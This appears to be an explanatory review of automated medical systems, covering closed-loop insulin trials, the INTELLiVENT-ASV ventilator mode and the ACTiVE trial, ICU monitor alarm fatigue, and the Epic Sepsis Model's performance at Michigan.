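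In one approach, called decision support, a nurse measures the patient's glucose, often every hour when insulin runs into a vein, and enters the result. The software calculates a new rate, and the nurse confirms it and sets the pump. Suppose the software calculates 0.4 units of insulin an hour for each millimole per litre (mmol/l) of glucose above 4. At 14 mmol/l, the suggested rate is 4 units an hour. If glucose falls to 9 mmol/l, the suggested rate falls to 2 units an hour.

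The nurse's confirmation can catch some errors. If she types 41 instead of 14, the software suggests almost 15 units an hour, and she may notice the sudden jump. She is less likely to notice a small error. Adjusting insulin given through a vein can also take up to two hours per patient per day (Boughton, Bally and colleagues, 2019, *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support*), which is too much for most general wards.

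A closed-loop system removes the confirmation. A sensor under the skin measures glucose continuously, a program calculates the dose, and a pump delivers insulin under the skin. Boughton and colleagues tested a system whose program set a new rate every 12 minutes. It used equations to predict how glucose would respond to insulin, and adjusted their values during treatment to fit each patient. Engineers wrote the equations and the safety rules, which capped the rate and suspended insulin when the sensor read 4.2 mmol/l or less, or when glucose was falling quickly.

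### What the hospital trials found

Bally, Thabit, Hovorka and colleagues (2018) ran the first large trial on general wards. They randomly assigned 136 adults with type 2 diabetes, in Bern and Cambridge, to a closed-loop system or usual insulin injections for up to 15 days. No one entered information about meals into the program.

The closed-loop group spent 65.8% of the time in the target range of 5.6 to 10.0 mmol/l, compared with 41.5% in the usual-care group. The difference was 24.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.6 to 30.0), or nearly six hours a day. All of the gain came from less time with high glucose, since time below the range was similar (10.6% with the closed loop and 9.0% with usual care). Finger-prick tests confirmed three episodes of glucose below 3.5 mmol/l in the closed-loop group and nine in the usual-care group, a difference that could be due to chance.

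Boughton and colleagues then tested the system on 43 patients who were receiving food through a tube or a vein. These patients' glucose is harder to control because feeding can stop without warning. Glucose was in the target range 68.4% of the time with the closed loop and 36.4% with usual care. Two closed-loop patients had a total of four episodes of low glucose, and five usual-care patients had a total of nine.

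Surgery is another difficult setting. *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 trial with 45 patients, used a wider target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/l. During the day, closed-loop patients spent 73.2% of the time in range, compared with 55.3% for the other patients. At night, the medians were 88.5% and 76.6%, but the evidence that the groups differed was borderline. Both groups spent very little time with low glucose at night.

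These trials are good evidence that closed loops control glucose better than usual care, but they do not show how much of the benefit comes from automation. In the trials by Bally, Boughton and their colleagues, patients in the usual-care group also wore sensors, but ward staff could not see the readings and relied on finger-prick tests. Continuous readings can help without automation if staff know how to use them. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which sensors, a dosing protocol and a specialist diabetes team raised time in range by about 15 percentage points without a closed loop. That trial used the wider target range, so its result is not directly comparable. A fairer test of automation would give both groups the same sensor, with nurses acting on the readings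 in one group and a closed loop doing so in the other.

The trials were also too small to measure rare harm. Bally, Boughton and their colleagues reported no severe low glucose among their 91 closed-loop patients, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 3% of patients. The main measure was glucose, so the results don't show that patients had fewer infections or lived longer.

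Hospital use remains limited. *Technology in the management of diabetes in hospitalised adults*, a 2024 review, noted that regulators had approved these systems only for use outside hospital. The 2026 position statement supports letting patients continue with their own closed-loop system in hospital if they can manage it safely, which staff should reassess at each contact. Based on expert opinion, it also advises involving specialists before a hospital starts a new patient on one.

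### When the sensor is wrong

A sensor that reads too high is especially dangerous in a closed loop, because the system gives insulin that the patient does not need. The error also delays the safety cut-off at 4.2 mmol/l. If the sensor reads 2 mmol/l too high, the cut-off takes effect only when true glucose has fallen to 2.2, the level at which the trials began to count low glucose as severe. If the sensor reads too low, the system withholds insulin while glucose rises.

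Both errors are more likely in hospital than at home. According to Olsen and colleagues, the causes include poor circulation, severe anaemia and pressure on the sensor, as when a patient lies on it. High doses of paracetamol and vitamin C can also interfere with some sensors, and many other hospital drugs remain untested for this effect.

Finger-prick tests provide a separate check on the sensor. The position statement recommends them regularly during a sensor's first 24 hours, and later whenever a reading is very low, very high or doesn't match the patient's symptoms. If the two readings disagree, staff should act on the lower one to avoid giving too much insulin. If the sensor can be recalibrated, staff should do so when the readings differ by more than 20% at glucose levels above 5.6 mmol/l, or by more than 1.1 mmol/l at lower levels. If the readings continue to disagree, staff should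 replace the sensor or stop using it. The decision-support method needs this check less because it usually starts from a blood test.

It is easier to detect when the sensor stops sending readings. In Boughton's trial, an alarm sounded, and the pump switched to a preset background rate after 30 minutes without data. A rate that suited the patient in the morning could be too high if she has since stopped eating, so a nurse still has to check her glucose.

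### When tubing is blocked or feeding stops

If the insulin tubing is blocked, the patient gets too little insulin and her glucose rises. A closed-loop system then increases the dose, but the extra insulin doesn't reach her either. The pump can detect a blockage from rising pressure, although this takes longer at low infusion rates. A leak at the skin may cause no rise in pressure, so staff should inspect the site for leaks and inflammation, according to the position statement. A nurse who sees glucose rising while the pump shows high doses should suspect the tubing before concluding that the patient needs more insulin.

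A pump can safely stop insulin only for a short time. Becker's Hospital Review's *3 medical device recalls to know* describes a software fault in Tandem's Mobi insulin pump, which patients wear at home. The fault could trigger a false motor-failure alert and stop insulin delivery, and the company had reports of four serious injuries.

If feeding stops, the danger is low glucose. A closed loop can reduce or suspend the insulin dose as glucose falls, even though it receives no direct information about the feed. This is an advantage over long-acting insulin, which can't be withdrawn once injected. But insulin already under the skin continues to work, so the patient may still need sugar.

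In Boughton's trial, one closed-loop patient's glucose fell to 2.9 mmol/l while the feeding tube was blocked. The patient was also not fully conscious, so staff had to give sugar into a vein. The pump could stop giving insulin, but it could not raise glucose. Boughton and colleagues recorded no severe hypoglycaemia, although their definition included any episode in which the patient needed help from staff.

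The position statement allows patients who must not eat to stay on a closed loop if they receive glucose through a vein. Staff can also raise the system's glucose target. The system can stay on during short operations, in which the patient misses no more than one meal, but the anaesthetist must be able to reach the pump and suspend or disconnect it. Before long or complex operations, staff should switch the patient to insulin given through a vein.

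## Ventilators that set themselves and the ACTiVE trial

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who can't breathe well enough alone, usually through a tube in the windpipe. In most intensive care units, doctors and nurses change its settings by hand as the patient's lungs improve or get worse. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on ventilators made by the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, makes many of these changes itself. It is a closed-loop system, like automatic insulin pumps, but it controls several settings at once, and a wrong setting can do harm within minutes. The mode follows equations and fixed rules, so it is not AI.

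### What the clinician enters

According to Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2024), the clinician enters the patient's sex and height, and the ventilator calculates a predicted body weight. Predicted weight is a better guide to lung size than actual weight because gaining fat does not make the lungs bigger.

The clinician then decides which of three settings the ventilator will control:

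- Minute volume is the amount of air the patient breathes per minute. The ventilator expresses it as a percentage of a standard volume for the patient's size.
- Oxygen is the percentage of oxygen in that air.
- PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure) is the pressure that remains in the lungs after each breath out. It helps to keep the air sacs open.

The clinician can also select a condition, which changes the starting values and some of the rules.

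| Condition selected | Minute volume at start | Oxygen at start | PEEP at start (cmH2O) |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 5 |
| Acute respiratory distress syndrome (severe injury to most of the lung) | 120% | 100% | 8 |
| Chronic hypercapnia (long-term high carbon dioxide, often from emphysema) | 100% | 60% | Staff set it |
| Brain injury | 100% | 60% | Staff set it |

Finally, the clinician checks the alarm limits and the target ranges for carbon dioxide and oxygen. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a critical care website's appraisal of the trial, the usual targets were 35–45 mmHg for carbon dioxide in exhaled air and 92–96% for oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen.

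The ventilator relies on three sensors. One in the breathing circuit measures airflow, another measures exhaled carbon dioxide, and a pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, estimates blood oxygen saturation.

### From carbon dioxide to a breath

If the patient makes no effort to breathe, the controller sets the minute volume from exhaled carbon dioxide. It uses the second-highest reading from eight breaths as its estimate of the level in the blood. If that reading is above the target range, the controller increases the minute volume to clear more carbon dioxide, and if it is below the range, the controller reduces the volume. The controller can set the volume between 70% and 200% of the standard. Hamilton Medical's *INTELLiVENT ASV faq troubleshooting quick guide* tells staff to switch to manual control if the patient needs less than 70%.

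The same minute volume can come from a few large breaths or many small ones. Large breaths take more work because they stretch the lungs further. Fast, small breaths lose more energy to friction, and more of each breath stays in the tube and windpipe, where it does no good. Otis, Fenn and Rahn published a formula in 1950 for the rate that needs the least work. For air that flows in a smooth wave, the rate *f*, in breaths per minute, satisfies:

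*f* + (π²/60) × *RC* × *f*² = *A* / *D*

*A* is the volume of air that reaches the air sacs each minute, and *D* is the dead space, the part of each breath that does not reach them. *RC* is the time constant, the time in seconds the lungs take to empty by about 63%. It is long when the airways are narrowed and short when the lungs are stiff.

Suppose a patient has a predicted weight of 70 kg and a target of 7,000 ml a minute. Typical values would be 154 ml for the dead space and 0.6 seconds for the time constant. *A* is then 7,000 − 154*f*, and the equation becomes 0.0987*f*² + 2*f* = 45.5. The solution is about 13.6 breaths a minute, each of about 515 ml, or 7.4 ml per kilogram.

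If carbon dioxide is too high and the controller raises the minute volume to 120%, the equation gives 15.5 breaths a minute of about 543 ml each. If the lungs instead become stiffer and the time constant falls to 0.3 seconds, it gives 16.2 breaths a minute of about 431 ml each. The ventilator's actual settings may differ somewhat, because it also uses a formula by Mead that minimises force and applies limits to protect the lungs. One limit caps each breath at 1.5 times the upper alarm limit for breath size. That alarm starts at 700 ml for this patient, so the cap is 1,050 ml unless staff change the alarm.

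After five breaths in a row that the patient starts and ends, the controller normally switches to following the patient's breathing rate. At 100% minute volume, the acceptable range is 2 to 10 breaths above the calculated rate, or about 16 to 24 a minute for the 70 kg patient. Breathing faster than this suggests that the patient is tiring, so the ventilator gives more support. If breathing is slower than this range, it gives less. The controller goes back to using carbon dioxide if the patient stops triggering breaths or if the carbon dioxide reading rises more than slightly above its target range. When staff have selected brain injury, the controller always uses carbon dioxide, because a high level can raise the pressure inside the skull.

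### Oxygen, pressure and weaning

If saturation falls below its target range, the controller can raise oxygen by a tenth of its current value every 30 seconds and PEEP by 1 cmH2O every six minutes. It combines the two according to a scheme from ARDSnet, a US research network. If saturation is too high, it usually reduces oxygen first, by a twentieth of its current value each minute, and then PEEP. Oxygen can therefore rise from 40% to 80% in about four minutes but takes about 14 minutes to fall back. If saturation becomes dangerously low, the ventilator immediately gives 100% oxygen and sounds an alarm.

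Weaning means reducing support until the patient can breathe alone. The Quick Wean function helps with this, but it is off by default, and a clinician must assess the patient before turning it on. It allows carbon dioxide to rise by up to 5 mmHg, which encourages the patient to breathe, and gradually lowers the minute volume to 70%. It also checks whether the patient is ready for a breathing trial, which tests how well they breathe with very little support.

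Staff can start the breathing trial themselves or let the ventilator start it once the patient has met the criteria for long enough. By default, automatic trials start only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. In ACTiVE, each breathing trial lasted about 30 minutes. If the patient began to struggle, the ventilator ended the breathing trial and restored the earlier support.

### What staff still decide, and where the mode is sold

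A patient can pass the breathing trial and still need the tube, for example because they are too drowsy to cough or keep the airway clear. The ventilator can't assess this. Under the manual, the physician makes the final decision on weaning and removing the tube. Staff also choose the targets, treat the cause of the lung failure, manage sedation and decide whether to turn the patient face down, which can improve oxygen levels. They can switch any of the three settings to manual control at any time.

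The mode is standard on one Hamilton Medical ventilator model and optional on five others. Hospitals in the Netherlands and Switzerland used it in ACTiVE. European law puts closed-loop devices of this kind in its highest risk class. The company warns that not all features are available in all markets. The mode's status in the United States is unclear, so a hospital there would need to check that the FDA's authorisation of its ventilator covers this mode.

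### What ACTiVE found

Earlier trials of the mode were mostly small and measured readings such as oxygen saturation. Sinnige, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days*, tested whether it improved patients' outcomes. Seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled adults between October 2020 and June 2025. Patients joined within an hour of starting ventilation if staff expected them to need it for at least 24 hours.

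The main outcome was ventilator-free days, which is how many of the first 28 days a patient was alive and off the ventilator. Patients who died counted as having none. The analysis covered 602 patients in the closed-loop group and 599 in the conventional group. Apart from the main outcome, most of the figures below come from The Bottom Line.

| Outcome | Closed loop | Conventional | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
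|---|---:|---:|---|
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) |
| Death within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% | Hazard ratio 1.04 (0.86 to 1.25) |
| Days on ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 days longer (0.0 to 1.4) |
| Severe low oxygen in the blood | 16.0% | 21.1% | 5.1 points lower, by subtraction |
| Rescue treatment, mainly turning face down | 14.4% | 20.3% | 6.0 points lower (1.7 to 10.2) |

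Closed-loop ventilation did not significantly increase ventilator-free days. The median was slightly higher with the closed loop, but the odds ratio, which uses the whole range of results, seems to slightly favour conventional care. Among survivors, time on the ventilator also tended to be shorter with conventional care.

The results for severe low oxygen and rescue treatment are more encouraging. A controller that responds within 30 seconds could plausibly prevent some episodes. But neither difference remained significant after Sinnige and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Without such a correction, 20 independent comparisons with no real effects would have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level. The results justify another trial, but they don't show that the mode prevents low oxygen.

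The trial also reported a better score for ventilation quality, based on whether readings and settings were in a good range. Patients in the closed-loop group were less often in the "critical" zone (26.9% versus 45.0%). However, only 13% of patients had enough data for this analysis, and the outcomes that matter to patients did not improve along with the score.

### Whom the trial left out

Sinnige and colleagues excluded patients who were pregnant, had a body mass index above 40, had recently had part of a lung removed, or had some chronic lung diseases or nerve and muscle diseases that prolong ventilation. They also excluded patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and those whose pulse oximeter readings were known to be unreliable. The results therefore provide little evidence about several groups for whom automatic control may be hardest.

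Ventilation had to start at once, so staff randomised patients first and asked them or their families for written consent within 72 hours. The analysis excluded 313 of the 1,514 randomised patients because nobody gave consent (19.9% of the closed-loop group and 21.4% of the conventional group). The similar rates are reassuring, but they don't rule out bias, because the missing patients in the two groups could have differed. Families of patients who died early might also have been harder to reach.

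The remaining patients were also very mixed. More than a quarter needed ventilation after a cardiac arrest, and another quarter because of a neurological problem. Many of these patients may have had fairly healthy lungs, and their time on a ventilator would have depended more on how well their brains recovered than on fine control of oxygen. This could have hidden a benefit for patients with lung disease, although the planned subgroup analyses found no sign that the effect differed between groups.

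ACTiVE compared the closed loop with unusually good conventional care. Specialist staff followed a protocol in which they aimed for breaths of 6–8 ml per kilogram, limited pressure in the lungs, and checked at least three times a day whether patients could breathe with less support. The closed loop might do more good in a unit with too few trained staff, but such a unit would also have fewer people who could notice its mistakes. Only a trial in that setting could show which effect is larger.

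### Why "no benefit" does not mean "equally good"

Sinnige and colleagues designed ACTiVE to test whether the closed loop was better, and to detect an average gain of 1.5 ventilator-free days. The trial did not show a gain, but this does not prove that the two methods are equivalent. To show equivalence, researchers must set the largest difference they would consider unimportant before the trial, then show that the confidence interval lies within that margin. PubMed, the US index of medical papers, labels ACTiVE an equivalence trial, which does not match its stated aim.

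The trial leaves the effect on deaths uncertain. If 36.5% of patients die with conventional ventilation, the confidence interval for the hazard ratio is compatible with about 32% to 43% dying with closed-loop ventilation, or roughly four fewer to seven more deaths per 100 patients. Neither extreme is likely, but few doctors would consider seven more deaths per 100 patients unimportant.

ACTiVE gives good evidence that the automated mode does not cause a very large increase in deaths when trained staff use it on suitable patients, which makes further trials easier to justify. The Bottom Line goes too far in concluding that the trial "establishes safety" of automated modes. A hospital that wants the mode mainly to save staff time would need a trial showing that any worsening in outcomes is within a margin patients would accept.

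### Alarms, adjustments and nurses' workload

Saving time is the most plausible benefit so far. Hamilton Medical advertises that the mode "turns you from a knob-turner into a supervisor", and two studies support at least the claim that clinicians adjust the settings by hand less often.

van Haren, Nabben and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of fully automated vs. conventional ventilation in postoperative cardiac surgery*, studied 220 patients during their first three hours on a ventilator after heart surgery. Nurses made 0.7 manual changes an hour to ventilation with the automated mode and 1.9 with conventional ventilation. They also acted less often to manage alarms (2.0 times an hour against 2.8), although the number of critical alarms was almost the same. Nurses gave the automated mode 8 out of 10 for acceptance and the conventional method 7.

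*Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* (Botta, van Meenen and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result for alarms. The study followed 53 intensive care patients who each had about three hours of automated and three hours of conventional ventilation, in random order. The automated mode changed oxygen or PEEP a median of 32 times per patient, while staff made a median of two changes during conventional ventilation. But the automated periods had an average of 6.9 oxygen-related alarms, against 1.4 in the conventional periods, and the alarms lasted longer. Despite the extra adjustments, patients spent no more time in the best oxygenation range.

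Both results can be right. Van Haren and colleagues counted all critical alarms in patients recovering from surgery, while Botta and colleagues counted only those related to oxygen. Some of the extra alarms, such as the one that sounds when the oxygen controller stops, exist only in the automated mode. These alarms are necessary, but they add to the noise that causes alarm fatigue.

Neither study measured workload directly. A nurse might save two minutes on adjustments but spend them finding out why an alarm is sounding. She may also check on the patient less often, since each manual change used to bring her to the bedside. Two authors on Botta's team disclosed ties to Hamilton Medical. One of them, Marcus Schultz, had worked part-time for the company and is also an author of ACTiVE.

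### When a reading is wrong

The controller can only work as well as its sensors. Each signal has a quality score, which drops if the signal is weak or unstable. But a strong signal can be wrong and still score high.

Pulse oximeters can make this kind of error. They shine light through the skin and estimate oxygen saturation from how much the blood absorbs. They more often read too high in patients with darker skin, and so miss low oxygen. Carbon monoxide poisoning can also make the blood look well supplied with oxygen when it isn't.

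If the oximeter reads 94% when true saturation is 88%, the controller receives a value in the middle of the target range and does not change the oxygen supply. The low-saturation alarm, normally set at 90%, does not sound. A person can find the error only by comparing the reading with a blood sample from an artery.

Hamilton Medical tells staff not to use automatic control of oxygen and PEEP if the two values differ by more than 5 percentage points, as they do here. If the gap is smaller, the clinician can shift the target range, by up to 4 points upwards in a patient with no special condition. A hospital should therefore compare the first blood sample with the oximeter reading before relying on the automatic mode, and compare them again if the patient's circulation changes.

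Exhaled carbon dioxide can mislead in a similar way. It normally reads 2–5 mmHg below the level in the blood, but the gap can be much wider in damaged lungs. In an example from the manual, the exhaled reading is 45 and the blood level is 55. If the doctor wants a blood level of 45, staff should lower the exhaled target to 35. A blood clot in the lungs could be more dangerous because it can lower the exhaled reading while the blood level rises. The controller might then reduce ventilation when the patient needs more.

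### When a sensor comes off

A sensor that falls off is easier for the machine to detect. If the oximeter signal is missing or unreliable for 30 seconds, the ventilator holds oxygen and PEEP at their current values, sounds an alarm and shows the controls as solid red circles. If the ventilator loses the carbon dioxide signal, it holds minute volume at its last value, or raises it to 100% if that value was lower.

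This fallback mode keeps the patient breathing but no longer responds to her oxygen level. The emergency increase to 100% oxygen is also inactive without an oximeter reading. If a patient on 30% oxygen has a collapsed lung while the oximeter clip is on the floor, she will stay on 30% until someone intervenes. The nurse therefore has to check the patient as well as the clip, and the manual requires separate monitoring for this reason.

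A partly blocked sensor is harder to spot than a missing one because mucus or water in the carbon dioxide adapter can produce a false reading that looks plausible. Staff need to inspect the adapter regularly and question a reading that changes when the patient's condition hasn't.

### When the patient or the settings are unsuitable

The ventilator adjusts itself without information about the patient's diagnosis. Staff must not use its automatic control of minute volume during cardiac arrest, when the patient has a breathing mask instead of a tube, or when a lot of air leaks through a hole between the airways and the space around the lung. The automatic control also works poorly in patients whose breathing repeatedly speeds up, slows down and stops.

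The machine may detect some of the consequences. For example, a high-priority alarm sounds if the minute volume swings widely within a short time, and according to the manual, staff should then check the patient and take manual control. But if staff forget to select brain injury, the ventilator may allow carbon dioxide to rise to a level that would be acceptable in other patients, and it has no sensor that measures pressure inside the skull.

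Staff can also start the ventilator with the wrong patient's details. When they turn on ventilation, they can choose "Last patient", which restores the previous height, sex, limits and settings. If they choose it by mistake, a woman 155 cm tall could get the settings of a man who was 190 cm. By a common formula, their predicted weights are about 48 and 84 kg, so her starting minute volume would be 75% too high. The carbon dioxide controller might later correct the total, but the alarm limits for breath size would still be wrong for her, so someone has to check the height on the screen.

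### When staff misread the mode

A ventilator can control some settings automatically and leave others to staff. In a patient with brain injury, for instance, it may adjust oxygen while staff have to set PEEP. A nurse who sees "INTELLiVENT-ASV" at the top of the screen could assume it controls both.

On the screen, blue marks circle each automatic setting, grey circles mark manual settings, and red circles show that the controller has stopped. The display is clear except during suctioning, leak tests and some other tasks, when automatic control pauses but in some cases the blue marks keep circling. The pause is usually short, and control resumes when the task ends, but a clinician who sees the moving blue marks in the meantime could think the machine is responding to the patient when it is not.

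A nurse could similarly mistake the "oxygen alert" for a limit. The alert warns staff when oxygen exceeds a level they have chosen, but it has no effect on how much oxygen the ventilator delivers.

### Rules for fallback, alarms and handover

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) advises makers of such devices. It is not legally binding, and a company can propose another way to show that its device is safe. The guidance recommends that companies follow IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop controllers, or an equivalent method. The standard covers fallback modes, alarms, ease of use and data recording. Companies that follow it also specify the device's response time, how far it overshoots its target and how it responds to disturbances such as a change in another treatment.

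For fallback modes, the FDA wants the device to detect unsafe conditions and let staff take over without obstruction. Manufacturers should allow for staff's reaction time and training. A fallback that is safe for five minutes may be enough in intensive care, with a nurse nearby, but not during a transfer between hospitals.

The device should alert staff when it enters a fallback mode, nears its safe limits or can no longer control the patient's condition. The FDA also describes how a device can hide a patient's decline by increasing treatment, which ordinary alarms may miss. For example, if a patient's lungs get worse, the ventilator might raise oxygen from 35% to 70% and keep saturation at 94%. The saturation alarm would not sound, and staff may not notice a decline they would have seen if they had been turning up the oxygen themselves. The device should therefore show how much treatment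 it is giving and how this has changed. On INTELLiVENT-ASV, staff can see both on a trend graph and can set the oxygen alert, but they have to choose a useful threshold.

Under the guidance, a device that hands control to staff should show why it changed mode, what it is doing now and how to fix the problem, so an alarm reading only "automatic control off" would not be enough. In the guidance's example of a drug pump that has lost a sensor, staff should also see the dose given so far and the recent vital signs. Before automatic control resumes, the pump should prompt staff to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime.

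INTELLiVENT-ASV clearly meets some of these recommendations with its named alarms and fixed rules for a lost signal. If a nurse only reattaches the sensor, automatic control resumes once the signal is reliable. If she switches the setting to manual, it stays manual until somebody changes it back, so a colleague on the next shift will need to know.

The FDA also recommends a log of mode changes, adjustments and staff actions. After an injury, investigators could use it to work out whether the sensor failed, the controller made a poor choice or nobody answered the alarm. Manufacturers can test the handover by disconnecting a sensor in a simulation and timing how long nurses take to notice and respond.

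## Bedside alarms and sepsis warnings

Intensive care nurses usually listen for alarms from patient monitors as well as ventilators, often for several patients at once. A patient monitor tracks the heart's electrical activity (the electrocardiogram, or ECG), blood pressure, breathing and oxygen saturation, and uses fixed rules to sound an alarm when one of them looks abnormal. Sepsis warnings cover hours instead of seconds, and many of the newer ones come from models trained on patients' records. Most monitor alarms and most sepsis warnings are false.

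### What sets off a monitor alarm

A threshold alarm sounds when a measurement stays above an upper limit or below a lower limit for a few seconds. In the adult intensive care units of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the usual limits for heart rate in 2013 were 50 and 130 beats a minute, and the lower limit for oxygen saturation was 90%. Nurses can change the limits for each patient.

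A rhythm alarm depends on the pattern of heartbeats. The software searches the ECG for the sharp spike that marks each beat of the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. If it finds no spike for five or six seconds, it reports asystole, meaning the heart has stopped. Six or more beats in a row that start in the ventricles, at 100 a minute or faster, count as ventricular tachycardia, a rhythm that can be fatal if it continues.

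The hospital chooses the signal for each of these alarms, from repeated triple beeps for a crisis to a silent message on the screen. The monitor also has technical alarms, for instance for a loose electrode. These can matter as much as the medical ones, because prolonged interference makes the monitor stop checking the heart rhythm. It then sounds a continuous tone like a foghorn until someone fixes the problem.

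### A month of alarms in San Francisco

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from UCSF's 77 adult intensive care beds in March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

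Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 rhythm alarms of six kinds. They could look at all seven ECG leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles, and at other signals such as blood pressure. They found that 88.8% were false.

| Alarm | Number judged | False |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asystole | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm with no effective heartbeat) | 158 | 32.3% |
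| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (ventricular beats at 50–100 a minute) | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (ventricular beats at 50 a minute or slower) | 1,260 | 96.7% |

One patient set off 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%. The software kept missing this patient's heartbeats because the ECG spikes were small in six of the seven leads, although the seventh lead showed them clearly. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

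Movement caused many of the rest. Brushing one's teeth can produce a trace that looks like ventricular tachycardia. In some cases one lead showed a normal heartbeat while the other six seemed to show a deadly rhythm. The bedside screen displayed only two leads and often left out the normal one, so a nurse would have had to print all seven to see that the alarm was false.

Many true alarms needed no treatment either. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines support drug treatment. These 12 episodes occurred in six patients, and all were life-threatening.

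The study covered one hospital and one make of monitor. It also examined only the alarms that went off, so it could not measure how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

### Alarm fatigue and ways to reduce it

In a case the press reported in 2010, low heart rate alarms sounded several times before a patient's heart stopped at a prestigious US hospital. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death, according to Drew and colleagues.

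Other research describes the same problem on a larger scale. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites studies in which nurses ignored alarms or turned them off when they should not have. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working hours responding to alarms, or more than four hours of a 12-hour shift. Figures like these show that nurses are overloaded, but they don't measure how many patients are harmed because a nurse missed an alarm.

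Hospitals can remove many alarms by changing settings. The manufacturer of UCSF's monitors had set accelerated ventricular rhythm to appear as a silent message, but the hospital made it audible. This rhythm accounted for a third of the alarms that the nurse researchers judged. Guidelines recommend no treatment for it, and none of the alarms coincided with an emergency call. In another case, a patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135, and the alarm limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour, some of them silent, for six days.

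A machine learning model could go further by learning from alarms that experts have labelled true or false, and holding back a new alarm if the other leads and the blood pressure look normal. But it might also hold back a true alarm. If such a filter had removed 80% of the false alarms in the San Francisco sample and only 1% of the true ones, nurses would have had 9,000 fewer alarms to deal with that month, but the filter would have silenced 14 true ones, possibly including one for a cardiac arrest.

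Showing that a filter is safe would also be difficult, because real emergencies are rare. Even if it let through the alarms for all 12 of the long episodes of ventricular tachycardia, its true miss rate could be as high as 22%. Developers would therefore need recordings from many more patients. A hospital could start by filtering the alarms where a mistake matters least, such as those for accelerated ventricular rhythm, and leave alarms for asystole and ventricular fibrillation unfiltered.

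### How the Epic Sepsis Model works

Sepsis treatment works better the sooner it starts, but early signs such as a fast heart rate and confusion have many other causes, and no single measurement on a monitor reveals the condition. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the most widely used electronic health record in US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. The model warns staff but does not recommend a treatment. That does not settle whether the law treats such a warning as a medical device.

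According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk. Epic penalized large weights during training so that chance patterns in the data would count for less.

The model uses information already in the patient's record. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists the second version's inputs as age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, drugs given, procedures and earlier use of care. The first version also used antibiotics as an input. Both versions produce a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

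### The test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals were already using. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and sepsis occurred in 7% of them.

The test measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The Epic model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

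*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a later review, reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% in the Michigan study. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who set off no alert. Those rates give the following numbers for every 1,000 admissions.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
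| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The model would find 23 of the 70 patients with sepsis and miss 47. It would also raise false alerts for 158 patients without sepsis, so staff would assess about eight patients for each one with sepsis. The table counts each admission once, but the real number of alerts could be higher because a patient's score can cross the threshold repeatedly. Doctors may have recognized sepsis in some of the patients the model missed.

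The two sets of figures differ partly because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers called these codes "imprecise", but accepted that the company's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. Hospitals can add a billing code for sepsis long after the illness began, so the code is a poor guide to whether a warning came in time. The Michigan team also disregarded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

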